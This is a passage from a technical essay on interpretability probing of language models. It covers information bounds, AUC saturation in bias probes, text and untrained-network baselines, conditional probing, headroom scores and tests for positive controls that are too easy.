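Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property before the representation $R$ is known, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected log loss cannot be lower than $H(T \mid R)$, so subtracting that loss from $H(T)$ gives a lower bound on the information $R$ carries about the property. A lower loss gives a tighter bound, so Pimentel and colleagues advise researchers to use the best probe they can find, however complex. This contradicts the usual preference for simple probes.

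By the data processing inequality, a model's activations cannot hold more information about a property than the input does. Pimentel and colleagues add an assumption, that the language model BERT never produces the same vector for two different sentences or positions. If so, the vectors determine the sentence exactly, and they hold the same amount of information about any linguistic property as the sentence itself. The assumption is mild, they argue, because there are only countably many sentences and uncountably many possible vectors. (They set aside the limited precision of numbers on a computer.)

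Later work further supports this assumption. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) treats each transformer layer as a particular kind of smooth function and proves that different prompts almost surely lead to different hidden states. The proof covers trained models of finite size, whereas an earlier one covered only models with random weights. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which tries to reconstruct a prompt from a model's last layer, starts from the same result. Only one text fits a given set of hidden states, so the difficulty is computing that text efficiently.

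If every layer preserves the whole input, then the mutual information $I(T;R_l)$ between any property $T$ and the vectors $R_l$ at all token positions is the same at every layer $l$. A single position can hold less information, and at layer 0 it holds nothing about the other tokens. But finding information about a property in a whole layer does not show where the model encodes it, because that information was already in the input.

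If a prompt contains two whole numbers, their layer-0 vectors determine whether the sum is odd. A probe with unlimited capacity could identify the numbers, add them, and score 100 per cent. A linear probe on the same two vectors cannot classify every case correctly, because the effect of one number's parity on the answer depends on the other number's parity. If a later layer computes the sum and stores its parity along a single direction, a linear probe will succeed there. Both layers hold the same information about the sum, but the linear probe's accuracy rises because the later layer stores that information in a different form.

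When a probe reads whole layers, the limits of the probe and its training data therefore determine how its score varies from layer to layer. The scores show how easily this probe can extract the property at each layer. Pimentel and colleagues call for a formal definition of "ease of extraction", since the amount of information in representations cannot explain why some are more useful than others.

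When a control scores perfectly at every layer, its scores cannot show whether layers differ in how much information they hold or how easily a probe can extract it. If half the statements contain a digit, $H(T)$ is 1 bit. A probe that never makes a mistake shows that the whole bit is present, so no other layer can hold more. The ease of extraction may still differ between layers, but accuracy cannot rise above 100 per cent to reflect this. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) turns the data-processing bound into a ceiling that researchers can estimate, which is the best score that the full input allows. A perfect control already reaches that ceiling at layer 0.

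### How a score saturates

A simple model of two classes shows how much a perfect score can hide. Suppose the probe's output follows a bell curve for each class, with the same spread, and the two means are $s$ standard deviations apart. Draw one example from each class. The difference between their scores has a mean of $s$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, because the variances of the two draws add. The AUC (another name for AUROC) is the probability that this difference is positive:

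$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the vectors themselves form two such clusters with the same covariance, this is the highest AUC that any classifier can reach, linear or not.

A separation of 2 gives an AUC of 0.921, 3 gives 0.983, and 4 gives 0.998. At 8 and 40, the AUC rounds to 1.000. Moving from 2 to 3 raises the AUC by 0.062, while moving from 8 to 40 raises it by less than one part in 100 million. Accuracy also saturates, but at slightly larger separations. With equally common classes and the best threshold, accuracy is $\Phi(s/2)$, where $s$ is the separation, which gives 97.7 per cent at 4 and 99.997 per cent at 8.

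The table applies the formula to an invented model. At every layer, the control's separation is exactly ten times the target's.

| Layer | Separation of control | AUC of control | Separation of target | AUC of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1.000 | 0.8 | 0.714 |
| 3 | 12 | 1.000 | 1.2 | 0.802 |
| 6 | 20 | 1.000 | 2.0 | 0.921 |
| 9 | 40 | 1.000 | 4.0 | 0.998 |
| 12 | 25 | 1.000 | 2.5 | 0.961 |

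Both properties become five times as separable between layer 0 and layer 9, then less separable by layer 12. Their AUC curves differ because the control already has a perfect score at layer 0, so its AUC can't rise any further, while the target's can. Someone comparing only the AUC curves would wrongly conclude that the model builds up the target with depth and holds the control constant.

### Bias probes at every depth

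In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) found this kind of saturation in real models. They probed BERT, four sizes of GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 for four demographic attributes: gender, race, religion and age. For each attribute, they filled in templates such as "The ... works as a ..." to make 340 pairs of sentences that differed only in a demographic marker, such as "man" and "woman". A linear probe then used the average of a sentence's token vectors to predict which group the sentence mentioned.

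At the middle layer, all 24 combinations of model and attribute had an AUC of 1.000. Hai and Li estimated the separation $s$ for each combination, which is the distance between the two class centres in standard deviations, adjusted for correlations between the dimensions. The AUC was the same even though the estimates varied almost fivefold, from 8.3 for gender in Qwen to 39.8 for age in the largest GPT-2. They conclude that an AUC near 1 on such pairs shows only that the separation is at least about 4, so it cannot be used to rank models.

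Printing more decimal places would not help, because even the smaller separations in this study would normally produce no errors. Pairing each of the 340 sentences in one group with each of the 340 in the other gives 115,600 pairs. At a separation of 8, the formula predicts that the best probe would put fewer than one in 100 million such pairs in the wrong order.

Hai and Li then probed every layer of BERT and the smallest GPT-2. On the paired sentences, the AUC was close to 1 at every depth, and they describe the choice of layer as "nearly irrelevant". One would expect this because the marker is an ordinary word with its own embedding, so the two groups already differ before the first block runs. A researcher who used this task as a positive control would learn that the pipeline works, but couldn't use the scores to tell where the model encodes the marker, since they are nearly the same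 at every layer.

Rewriting the sentences changed the separations more than the AUC scores. When a language model paraphrased the templates in more natural wording, the estimated separation for age in the smallest GPT-2 fell from 18.8 to 7.6, but the AUC stayed at 1.000. For gender in Qwen, the separation fell from 8.3 to 2.8, which was low enough to bring the AUC down to 0.984, close to the 0.977 the formula predicts.

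Other cases fit the formula less well. For race in Qwen, the estimated separation on the paraphrases was 5.7, which should give an AUC that rounds to 1.000, but the measured value was 0.990. The formula assumes the best possible probe on two ideal clusters, and real vectors and trained probes can fall short of that. A score can therefore drop below 1.000 at a somewhat larger separation than the formula implies.

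### A lower score can be just as blind

Researchers might try to fix a saturated control by making the task harder. Whether this works depends on what makes it harder. Hai and Li mixed the marked sentences with neutral ones, which refer to "a person" or "an individual" and whose labels they assigned at random. If a share $\alpha$ of the texts carries a marker, and the neutral texts lie midway between the two groups, the best achievable AUC is

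$$\alpha^2 A(s) + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,A(s/2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\alpha)^2,$$

where $A(d) = \Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$ is the AUC from the earlier formula for two groups that are $d$ standard deviations apart.

The three terms correspond to the possible kinds of pair when one text is drawn from each label. With 30 per cent of texts marked, both texts carry a marker in 9 per cent of pairs, and the groups being compared are $s$ apart. Exactly one text carries a marker in 42 per cent of pairs, and the distance is $s/2$. In the remaining 49 per cent, neither text has a marker to indicate its label, so the probe is right half the time.

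For $s = 8$ this gives $0.09 \times 1.000 + 0.42 \times 0.998 + 0.245 = 0.754$. For $s = 40$, both values of $A$ are 1 and the total is 0.755.

| Separation | AUC, every text marked | AUC, 30 per cent marked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.760 | 0.581 |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.647 |
| 3 | 0.983 | 0.693 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.722 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0.754 |
| 40 | 1.000 | 0.755 |

A score of 0.755 is the highest possible here, even though it is well below 1, because no probe can classify the neutral texts. Mixing them in makes the score respond over a somewhat wider range, since a rise from 4 to 8 now adds 0.032 instead of 0.002. Beyond 8, the score is as insensitive as before. Flipping a tenth of a control's labels at random would have a similar effect. A probe that had been perfect at every layer would now score 90 per cent at every layer, and the curve would be just as flat.

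Saturation therefore depends on whether a change in the activations can still change the score. A score near 1 is the most obvious case, but any score is saturated if it has reached the best value the task allows.

### Why the layers still differed on mixed text

The formula seems to conflict with another of Hai and Li's results. When they scanned the layers on text with 30 per cent of the sentences marked, the best layer's AUC was between 0.9 and 6.0 points higher than the last layer's in all eight combinations of model and attribute. If every layer had a separation of 8 or more, then under the formula their AUCs could differ by at most 0.1 points.

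The two results are compatible because the formula gives the best score any probe could reach, and a trained probe does not reach it. Each mixed dataset had 300 texts, 90 of them marked, and the trained probes scored between 0.67 and 0.73 at the middle layer, which is 0.03 to 0.08 below the predicted maximum. Hai and Li attribute the gap to the small training sample. In synthetic data, where they could score with the known best direction, the formula was accurate to within 0.006, and probes that had to learn the direction approached the maximum from below.

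A wider separation makes the direction easier to learn. The vectors in BERT and the smallest GPT-2 have 768 dimensions, far more than the number of training texts, so a probe can fit the random labels of the neutral texts along with the real ones. Fitting the random labels pulls the probe away from the best direction, though probably less when the marked groups are far apart. Across the 24 combinations, the estimated separation predicted the ranking of the mixed-text scores fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.85, but these examples show clear exceptions.

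| Model and attribute | Estimated separation | AUC, every text marked | AUC, 30 per cent marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, gender | 8.3 | 1.000 | 0.686 |
| GPT-2 Small, gender | 10.4 | 1.000 | 0.699 |
| BERT, gender | 13.3 | 1.000 | 0.671 |
| GPT-2 Medium, race | 21.3 | 1.000 | 0.728 |
| GPT-2 Large, age | 33.3 | 1.000 | 0.708 |
| GPT-2 XL, age | 39.8 | 1.000 | 0.728 |

The same explanation may account for the differences between layers. The last layer may have much the same maximum as the others, but probes there may fall further short of it. This is an inference from Hai and Li's results, as they do not make this argument about layers. One piece of evidence is that BERT's probes fell furthest below the formula overall, and BERT also gained more than GPT-2 from choosing the best layer.

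Alternatively, the separation at the last layer may be small enough to lower the maximum itself. That could explain some of the difference but probably not the largest gaps. A fall of 6 points would require a separation of about 3, which would lower the AUC on the paired sentences to 0.983, but the paired scores stayed close to 1 at every depth. Training the probes on more texts could settle the question. The gaps should shrink as the sample grows if probes learn more slowly at some layers, but remain if the maximum differs.

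The mixed-text curve measures ease of extraction. The best layer was layer 1 or 2 in five of the eight combinations. Hai and Li attribute this to the evidence being a particular word, since information about individual words is strongest in early layers. That explanation is reasonable, but it would be a mistake to conclude that BERT or GPT-2 determines a person's gender in layer 1. The probe only needs to detect the word "woman" in an average of the vectors, which is easiest before later blocks have changed them much.

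### Objections

A perfect score at every layer shows that the probe can read the property from layer 0 onwards. If digits became readable only at layer 4, the probe would do no better than a coin flip at layer 3, with about a one-in-a-million chance of classifying all 20 balanced examples correctly. The perfect score is therefore strong evidence against every hypothesis that the property becomes readable after layer 0. The likelihood ratio is 1 only between hypotheses under which the property is readable at every layer, or between hypotheses about some other property, such as truth.

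Researchers usually choose a positive control because its answer is plain from the words, so they already expect a probe to find it in the embeddings. A perfect score at layer 0 is more interesting for a property that was supposed to require context. Even then, it is a finding about the embeddings or the dataset. For instance, the templates might give the answer away.

Another objection is that a flat curve may be correct because the property really is present at every layer. This is quite likely for facts about individual words. A transformer block usually adds its output to the vector it receives, so information from the embedding can persist unless a later block cancels it. A flat curve is useful to someone who only wants a working detector for similar data, because they can use any layer.

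A perfect score at every layer is compatible with very different accounts of what the model does. The separation could be constant, or it could rise fivefold and fall again, as in the invented example. The model could use the property at layer 3, at layer 10 or nowhere. The flat curve supports only the claim that the property is readable at every layer. It doesn't show that a layer curve would reveal a location if there were one, which researchers need to know before they trust the target's curve.

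The most useful objection in practice is that margins can vary while accuracy stays the same. Even when accuracy is perfect at every layer, the activations may hold plenty of evidence about differences between layers, just as Hai and Li's separations of 8 to 40 are evidence of differences between models. The likelihood argument is about the score, so it does not apply to a different measurement of the same activations. A researcher could report the estimated separation at each layer, and the control might have a clear peak.

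The ordinary estimate of the separation between classes can be large even when the classes do not differ. In one such test, with 300 examples and 768 dimensions, it was 3.24, which would suggest an AUC of about 0.99 when the true value is 0.5. Hai and Li reduced the estimate to 0.50 by measuring the difference between the class centres separately on two halves of the data, so that chance differences in one half do not reinforce those in the other. When a probe can separate the training classes perfectly, its log loss depends partly on how strongly the researcher penalises large weights, because the probe can keep lowering its training loss by scaling them up.

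The separations also depend on the sentences' wording, since paraphrasing roughly halved them. A peak at layer 9 on one set of templates might appear at a different layer on another. A wide margin at some layer supports only the claim that the property can be read from that layer.

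## Measuring what the input alone gives away

A probe can predict a property from a model's activations even when the model did nothing to compute it. A program that scans a statement for digits would match the probe's perfect score on the digit control. Researchers therefore try to predict the same labels without some or all of the model's computation, and compare the result with the probe's score. Four such baselines are common.

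| Baseline | What it holds fixed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Word or character n-grams | The texts, the labels and the split into training and test items | Similarities between words, and cues that depend on distant words |
| Layer 0 | The same, plus what the model has learned about individual tokens | Cues that depend on how words combine |
| Untrained network | The texts, the architecture and the size of the vectors | What any trained model would know about words and grammar |
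| Smaller trained model | The prompt and a general knowledge of language | Details of the prompt that only the larger model picks up |

### Words and characters

A classifier trained on counts of n-grams (runs of $n$ consecutive words or characters) uses nothing from the model. If this classifier scores as well as the probe on the same held-out items, the wording is enough to explain the probe's score.

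This baseline can expose a problem that shuffled labels miss. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* probes five language models for features of a story that affect how people assign blame, such as whether a character acted intentionally. The researchers also trained a classifier on the words of each story, using TF-IDF, which gives rare words more weight. The probes beat the shuffled-label control in all five models, but the researchers report that the probes beat the text classifier across most layers only in the three largest, which have 4 to 8 billion parameters. With only the shuffled-label control, the results for the two smallest models would have looked as secure as the rest.

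An n-gram classifier is a fairly weak baseline. The weight it learns for "dog" doesn't apply to "puppy", whereas a probe can use the similarity between the two words' vectors. The probe might then win only because the model's embeddings group similar words, without any contribution from the layers above.

### The embedding layer

A probe on layer 0 can use those resemblances too, so comparing it with a probe on a later layer isolates what the attention and feed-forward blocks have added. For a property of a whole text, researchers usually average the layer-0 vectors over the tokens. This loses word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same vector unless the model adds position information to its embeddings.

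Averaging over tokens matters because a single position is often useless at layer 0, as the last token is in *Have I Seen Enough?*. A later layer might beat such a baseline only because it copied a telltale word from elsewhere in the prompt. A fair layer-0 baseline therefore needs access to every token the later layer could have used.

Embeddings are also learned during training. A high score at layer 0 shows that the property does not require computation in context, but the score may still depend on a good deal that the model has learned about each word.

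### An untrained network

An untrained-model baseline removes that learning. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared trained and untrained LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sentence word by word. Each had an embedding layer followed by two recurrent layers. The probes were MLPs with 1,000 hidden units. In one task they predicted which of 45 parts of speech each word was. In the other, supertagging, they predicted which of 1,327 finer categories described how the word combines with its neighbours.

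They also varied how much data they trained the probe on. The table compares the accuracy of the best layer of any network with the accuracy of a rule that assigns each word its most common tag in the training data.

| Task and share of probe training data | Most common tag | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, 100 per cent | 89.9 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| Parts of speech, 10 per cent | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
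| Parts of speech, 1 per cent | 81.8 | 79.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertags, 100 per cent | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| Supertags, 10 per cent | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertags, 1 per cent | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

With all the data, the trained networks beat the simple rule by 7.1 points on parts of speech and 21.5 on supertags, while the untrained networks beat it by 3.9 and 13.8. With 1 per cent of the data, the untrained networks fell below the simple rule on both tasks, while the trained ones lost only 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on supertags.

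Zhang and Bowman suspected that a random network mixes recoverable information about neighbouring words into each vector, so a probe with enough data can memorise which combinations of words go with which tags. They tested this by training probes to identify a nearby word from a single hidden state. Probes on the untrained networks did better than probes on any of the trained ones, so the trained networks' advantage in tagging can't come from preserving the neighbouring words more faithfully.

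Accuracy also peaked at one layer in the untrained networks. In one of them, accuracy on parts of speech was 90.1 per cent at layer 0, 93.8 at layer 1 and 90.3 at layer 2. In a trained network, that pattern might look like evidence that layer 1 computes the part of speech and layer 2 begins to lose it. Most of the trained networks also did better at layer 1 than at layer 2, and Zhang and Bowman suggest that this may be due to the architecture rather than the training. When they cut the probe's data to 1 per cent, the same untrained network scored 79.5, 74.5 and 68.8, so the peak moved to layer 0.

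A study that interprets the shape of a trained model's curve should plot the untrained model's curve beside it, using the same probe and amount of data.

### What beating an untrained network leaves open

In *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) argue that beating an untrained network is not enough to show that a model encodes grammar. They propose an alternative explanation, the context-only hypothesis, in which the probe uses only the identities of the surrounding words. A probe might score higher on a trained model because the model compresses those words into a form the probe can use more easily, without representing any grammatical structure.

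Their measurements on BERT show that a probe can identify nearby words from a single token's vector. At layer 3, a probe identified the next word correctly 62.3 per cent of the time, compared with at most about 12 per cent at layer 0. Accuracy for words two steps away peaked at layer 6, at 24.2 per cent. This may explain some layer curves. Accuracy should peak early for a task that depends on adjacent words and later for one that depends on more distant words, even if no layer specialises in either task.

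Zhang and Bowman partly answer this objection for LSTMs, because their untrained networks preserved nearby words better than the trained ones did. But Kunz and Kuhlmann compare BERT's later layers with its layer 0 rather than with an untrained copy, so it's unclear whether the same answer works for BERT.

The two studies also seem to disagree about small training sets. Training the probe on less data made Zhang and Bowman's trained networks look much better than the untrained ones. In Kunz and Kuhlmann's experiments, probes trained on up to 1,024 examples named the grammatical relation between two words more accurately from BERT's layer 0 than from layer 6, though layer 6 gave higher accuracy with more data.

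Zhang and Bowman's tables suggest that both findings can hold at once. For their language model trained on 63 million sentences, reducing the probe's training data to 1 per cent widened the model's lead over the untrained network on parts of speech from 3.1 to 15.3 points, but narrowed its lead over its own layer 0 from 6.3 to 5.1. A small training set severely handicaps a probe on random vectors, because the probe must learn each word from scratch. Trained embeddings reduce this handicap, because words are easy to recognise and similar words have similar vectors. No single training set size is fair to every baseline, so it is safer to report results for several.

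### A smaller model reading the same prompt

An untrained network is too weak a baseline for studies that probe for what a model is about to do, because any competent reader might predict the behaviour from the prompt. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) used a smaller trained model as the baseline instead.

The larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, received 100 requests for mildly objectionable text, such as a message with an unkind premise. It responded to 42 of them by asking for clarification. A probe on the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, predicted these cases with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.866. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so chance is 0.5.)

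Some requests are more ambiguous than others, and the probe might be detecting that ambiguity. Jalal-Kamali therefore trained the same kind of probe, with the same labels, on the activations of Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model that had produced none of the responses. This probe reached 0.72, so its margin over chance was about 60 per cent of the larger model's.

The other 15 points are harder to interpret. They may reflect the 70B model's own choice of response, but Jalal-Kamali notes that the larger model may also represent the same prompt in more detail. The estimate is also rough, because each score has a standard error of about 3 to 5 points with 100 prompts, and 0.866 is the best result from about 20 layers.

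With this baseline, the signal seems to begin later than it does with shuffled labels, which every probed layer from layer 4 onwards beat. The 70B model's score was 0.74 at layer 20, barely above the smaller model's, and between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 onwards. The evidence that the 70B model holds more than the smaller one can extract from the prompt therefore appears somewhere between layers 20 and 36.

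### Tasks with too little to find

Sometimes the task itself is the problem. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra et al., 2020) compared BERT and similar models, whose vector for a word depends on the sentence, with representations that ignore context. These included fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector learned from text, and a one-hot encoding, which gives each word a 1 in its own slot and zeros everywhere else.

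The tasks were labelling parts of speech and naming the grammatical relation between two given words, both common in probing studies. When the researchers considered only simple probes, one-hot and random vectors nearly always seemed to encode more linguistic structure than BERT. They call this result nonsensical and explain that the identity of the word is usually the most important clue on such tasks, and a one-hot vector presents it in the easiest possible form. Considering only the most accurate probe does not help either, because that amounts to building the best tagger.

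To fix this, they trained probes of many different complexities and plotted accuracy against complexity. They measured complexity partly by how well a probe could memorise shuffled labels in its training data. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the area under the curve of optimal probes gives a score for the representation. Even on this fuller score, fastText sometimes beat BERT.

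Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the tasks were too easy to separate contextual from non-contextual representations. When they switched to full dependency parsing, in which the probe must recover the grammatical structure of the whole sentence, they found a wide gap between the two groups that the easier tasks had hidden.

Part-of-speech labelling failed as a positive control here because nearly any reasonable representation will pass, including one that contains only the word. That is also why it is a tempting choice. Full parsing leaves more room for a layer that has combined words to do better than one that has not.

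### What a layer adds to a baseline

Subtracting a baseline's score from the probe's can underestimate what a layer has contributed. Suppose a target is the sum of two independent quantities, $A$ and $B$, with equal variance. The baseline's simple features reveal only $A$, and a later layer has discarded $A$ but computed $B$. The baseline and the probe each explain half the variance, so both have an $R^2$ of 0.5. The difference is zero, even though the layer has computed $B$, which the simple features don't reveal.

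Conditional probing, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids this mistake by giving the baseline features to both probes. If $O$ stands for those features and $H$ for the layer's activations, the gain is

$$R^2_{O,H} - R^2_{O},$$

where the first term is the score of a probe that receives both. In the example it is $1.0 - 0.5 = 0.5$. The original method used the model's embedding layer as $O$, but Garg points out that any stated set of simple features can take its place. This is useful for comparing layers, since a later layer may make individual words harder to identify while adding information about the sentence.

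The gain still has no natural scale. A gain of 0.1 is small if 0.5 was possible and impressive if the input allowed only 0.12. Garg addresses this by combining the baseline with a ceiling. For a numerical target $T$, the floor is the largest share of its variance that any predictor could explain from $O$, and the ceiling is the largest share that any predictor could explain from the full input $I$:

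$$\text{floor} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[T \mid O])}{\operatorname{Var}(T)}, \qquad \text{ceiling} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[T \mid I])}{\operatorname{Var}(T)}.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[T \mid O]$ is the average value of $T$ among inputs with the same simple features, which is the best prediction those features allow. The headroom is the difference between the floor and the ceiling, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

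$$U = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

$U$ is 0 when the probe only matches the simple features and 1 when it extracts everything the input allows. It is negative when the probe does worse than the simple features, which can happen because the layer has lost information or because the probe is too simple to read what the layer encodes. Putting the conditional probe's score into the same formula gives a version of $U$ that does not penalise a layer for losing what $O$ already provides.

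In his main test case, Garg trained small transformers to combine several studies of the same effect. The model receives each study's estimate and its sampling variance, a measure of how noisy the estimate is. It must infer the heterogeneity, which is how much the true effect varies between studies, from the scatter of the estimates. The probe's target is the logarithm of the studies' total precision, which depends on both the noise and the heterogeneity. Garg calculated the floor from the sampling variances alone and the ceiling from the variances and estimates together. He could calculate both exactly because he designed the process that generates the data.

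| Test data | Floor | Ceiling | Probe | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.63 / 0.81 = 0.78 |
| Sampling noise dominates | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.31 / 0.38 = 0.82 |

The raw score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, which looks like a failure of the representation. But the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, so the new data contained much less information about the target, and the model kept a similar share of what was available. Conditional probing alone would have been misleading too, because its gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31. (Those figures come from linear probes.)

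Headroom can disappear because the ceiling falls or because the floor rises. In this example the ceiling fell because the estimates no longer showed the heterogeneity clearly. With the digit control, the floor already equals the ceiling, so the headroom is zero and $U$ is undefined at every layer.

If the floor and ceiling are fixed for a dataset, $U$ only shifts and stretches the layer curve, so the best layer stays the same. But it can change the first layer where the curve rises above what the simple features provide, as happened with the smaller model's 0.72.

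### Four published studies against a text baseline

Garg also calculated floors for four well-known studies of language models, using only descriptions of their inputs. The ceiling for Othello is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board. He could not estimate a ceiling for the other three, so he set it to 1. The table lists some of the comparisons, scored by $R^2$ for places and by accuracy for the rest.

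| Target | Floor | Published probe | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of New York City places, Llama-2 70B | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Othello board as black, white or empty, linear probe | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello board as mine, theirs or empty, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Truth, trained on number comparisons and tested on translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Attributes of the user | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 | Too little headroom |

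Gurnee and Tegmark reported that Llama-2 represents the coordinates of named places. Spelling alone predicts much of this information, perhaps because names follow the languages of a region. Counts of two- to four-character sequences predicted the coordinates with an $R^2$ of 0.61 for places worldwide and 0.46 for places in the United States. The published probes still recovered 63 to 77 per cent of the headroom above these scores, so the broader finding holds up. It doesn't hold up within New York City, where the names often contain boroughs and street numbers. There the 95 per cent interval for the character-count score ran from 0.29 to 0.37, while the probes scored 0.22 on the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.36 on the 70-billion-parameter model.

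The Othello studies concern a transformer trained on the moves of the board game, in which players flip each other's discs. Garg's floor uses who placed each disc but ignores all later flips. It scored 0.80, higher than the linear probe's 0.74 for the colour of each square. The probe's low score reflected a mismatch between the labels and the form in which the model stores the board, so it doesn't show that the model fails to track the flips. A nonlinear probe recovered 45 per cent of the headroom, and a linear probe scored 0.99 when the labels were the current player's discs and the opponent's instead of black and white. (The rounded scores in that row give a $U$ of 0.95, while Garg reports 0.92.)

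Marks and Tegmark's study of truth shows how changing the test set can give a probe room to beat the text floor, the score a classifier gets from the wording alone. The floor was near chance on most of their datasets, but it was 0.97 to 0.99 on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another. A claim that begins "ninety-five is larger than" is usually true whatever follows, so the wording mostly predicts the answer. When Garg trained the text classifier on those comparisons and tested it on Spanish–English translations, it scored 0.49. The published probes reached 0.97 on the same transfer, where a probe that had learned only the wording of the comparisons would also have failed.

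Chen and colleagues reported that probes could predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat's activations. An n-gram classifier on the same conversations did about as well, and every published probe of this kind scored within the classifier's 95 per cent interval. The conversations were role-played and written to reveal the attribute, so the activations could add almost nothing to what the text already reveals. Garg therefore rightly draws no conclusion about whether the model represents its users.

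These values of $U$ are approximate. The probe has recovered more of the headroom than they show if the true ceiling is below 1, and less if a better text classifier would raise the floor. The comparison also depends on the type of classifier used, since a flexible text classifier can beat a linear probe even when the activations contain more information. Garg is the paper's only author, and an independent attempt to reproduce the floors would be a useful check.

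### How strong a baseline should be

*Excess Separability* tests whether a probe can detect that a model was trained on a benchmark's questions. The probe is meant to distinguish suspect questions from reference questions, so it could succeed by picking up a difference in topic or style. Passing a random-label control would not rule out a difference in topic, because random labels have no connection to either set. The study therefore also requires a surface classifier, which measures how well the text alone separates the two sets. This classifier combines averaged layer-0 vectors, character n-grams, statistics such as length and punctuation, and the probabilities that an independent model assigns to the text. Adding features to a baseline does not always make it stronger.

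In simulations with no contamination, a test of the probe's largest lead over the surface baseline gave false alarms 3 per cent of the time when the baseline had 96 features, the same number as the activations. With 400 features the rate was 53 per cent, and with 1,200 it was 99 per cent. The probe's lead grew because the baseline's accuracy fell from 65.2 to 57.0 per cent as features were added and the classifier had to estimate more weights from the same number of items.

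Kunz and Kuhlmann found that size can have the opposite effect. When they doubled the length of ELMo's word embeddings by repeating each vector, the embeddings beat ELMo's first recurrent layer on training sets of up to about 2,000 examples. Repeating the vectors added no information, but it changed how fast the probe learned. Researchers should match the number of features where they can, and otherwise show that the result holds when the baseline's size changes.

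A more general objection is that a critic could dismiss any probing result they dislike by strengthening the baseline until the probe's advantage disappears. By the data processing inequality, no probe on any layer can outperform a baseline that receives the whole prompt and has unlimited capacity, whatever the property or model.

Garg proposes choosing the target, the simple features and the full input based on the research question, before looking at any probe scores. For Othello, the question was whether the model tracks flips, so the baseline should use who placed each disc but not simulate the flips. A program that simulates them would score 100 per cent by doing the computation in question, so its score would not be evidence that the model doesn't do it. When the research question allows more than one baseline, Garg recommends a nested series, in which each baseline includes the previous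 one. A study of truth might start with word counts, add pairs of words and then add layer-0 vectors. Readers can then see which addition, if any, removes the probe's advantage.

Choosing a baseline in advance prevents researchers from tailoring it to the result, but they still have to judge which features count as simple, and they may choose a baseline that is too weak. Kunz and Kuhlmann doubt that any baseline could show that a representation contains linguistic structure until researchers fully understand the model. They are right that a probe can beat every chosen baseline by using some other helpful feature. Their objection has less force against the narrower claim that a layer makes a property easier to predict than a stated set of features does. Researchers can test that claim at every layer with the same baseline.

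## Tests for a positive control that is too easy

A positive control is too easy for a claim about layers if it would have given the same scores wherever the model encoded the target property. Four tests can detect this using only the control's data. A researcher can therefore run them before looking at the target, and can replace a bad control without knowing which result the replacement will favour.

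Before testing whether a positive control is too easy, researchers need to check that it passes, and chance is not always the right threshold. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study of truth probes, compared its positive control with probes fitted to permuted labels. The 95th percentile of the permuted-label scores was about 0.58, above the chance level of 0.50, at least partly because of sampling error.

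### Test 1: can the input alone pass?

Researchers can test whether a positive control is too easy by scoring it with a text classifier, a probe on layer 0 and a probe on an untrained copy of the model, using the same training and test items each time. The control is too easy if any of these scores is within sampling error of the main probe's best score, because the control then can't show that the trained layers add anything.

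A probe that reads a single position can be at chance at layer 0 by design, as in *Have I Seen Enough?*, so the layer-0 probe needs every token that the later probes could draw on. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) probed six models to identify which of five languages a text was in. For English text in Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 20.0 per cent at layer 0, which is chance, and 99.8 per cent after the first block. The first block might be identifying the language, or the probe might be reading a token that all five languages share, such as a full stop, which picks up information from the rest of the text in that block. A text classifier that uses only the words would help to settle this, since a perfect score would make the second explanation much more likely.

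A positive control can pass a surface-text test even when the probe's score is perfect. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) probed a model for the nationality of the persona it had been given for academic writing. The probe scored 1.000 on held-out items at layer 18, while a classifier that used only the surface text scored 0.463. The probe's result is therefore not explained by wording that the classifier can detect.

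A control can pass Test 1 and still be too easy, because a score can depend on training and yet be the same at every trained layer. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) trained a linear probe for each of 164 concepts on one layer of a language model. The median accuracy was 0.653 on an untrained network, which left plenty of room for improvement, and 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint. But about 145 of the 164 probes scored 0.99 or above on every trained checkpoint. *Calibrated concept profiles* concludes that accuracies this close to the ceiling "cannot order" its concepts, layers or checkpoints.

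### Test 2: do the layers differ by more than sampling error?

One test is to compare the control's scores at different layers on the same held-out items. The control is too easy if no two layers differ by more than sampling error, because the scores then can't show where the model encodes the property.

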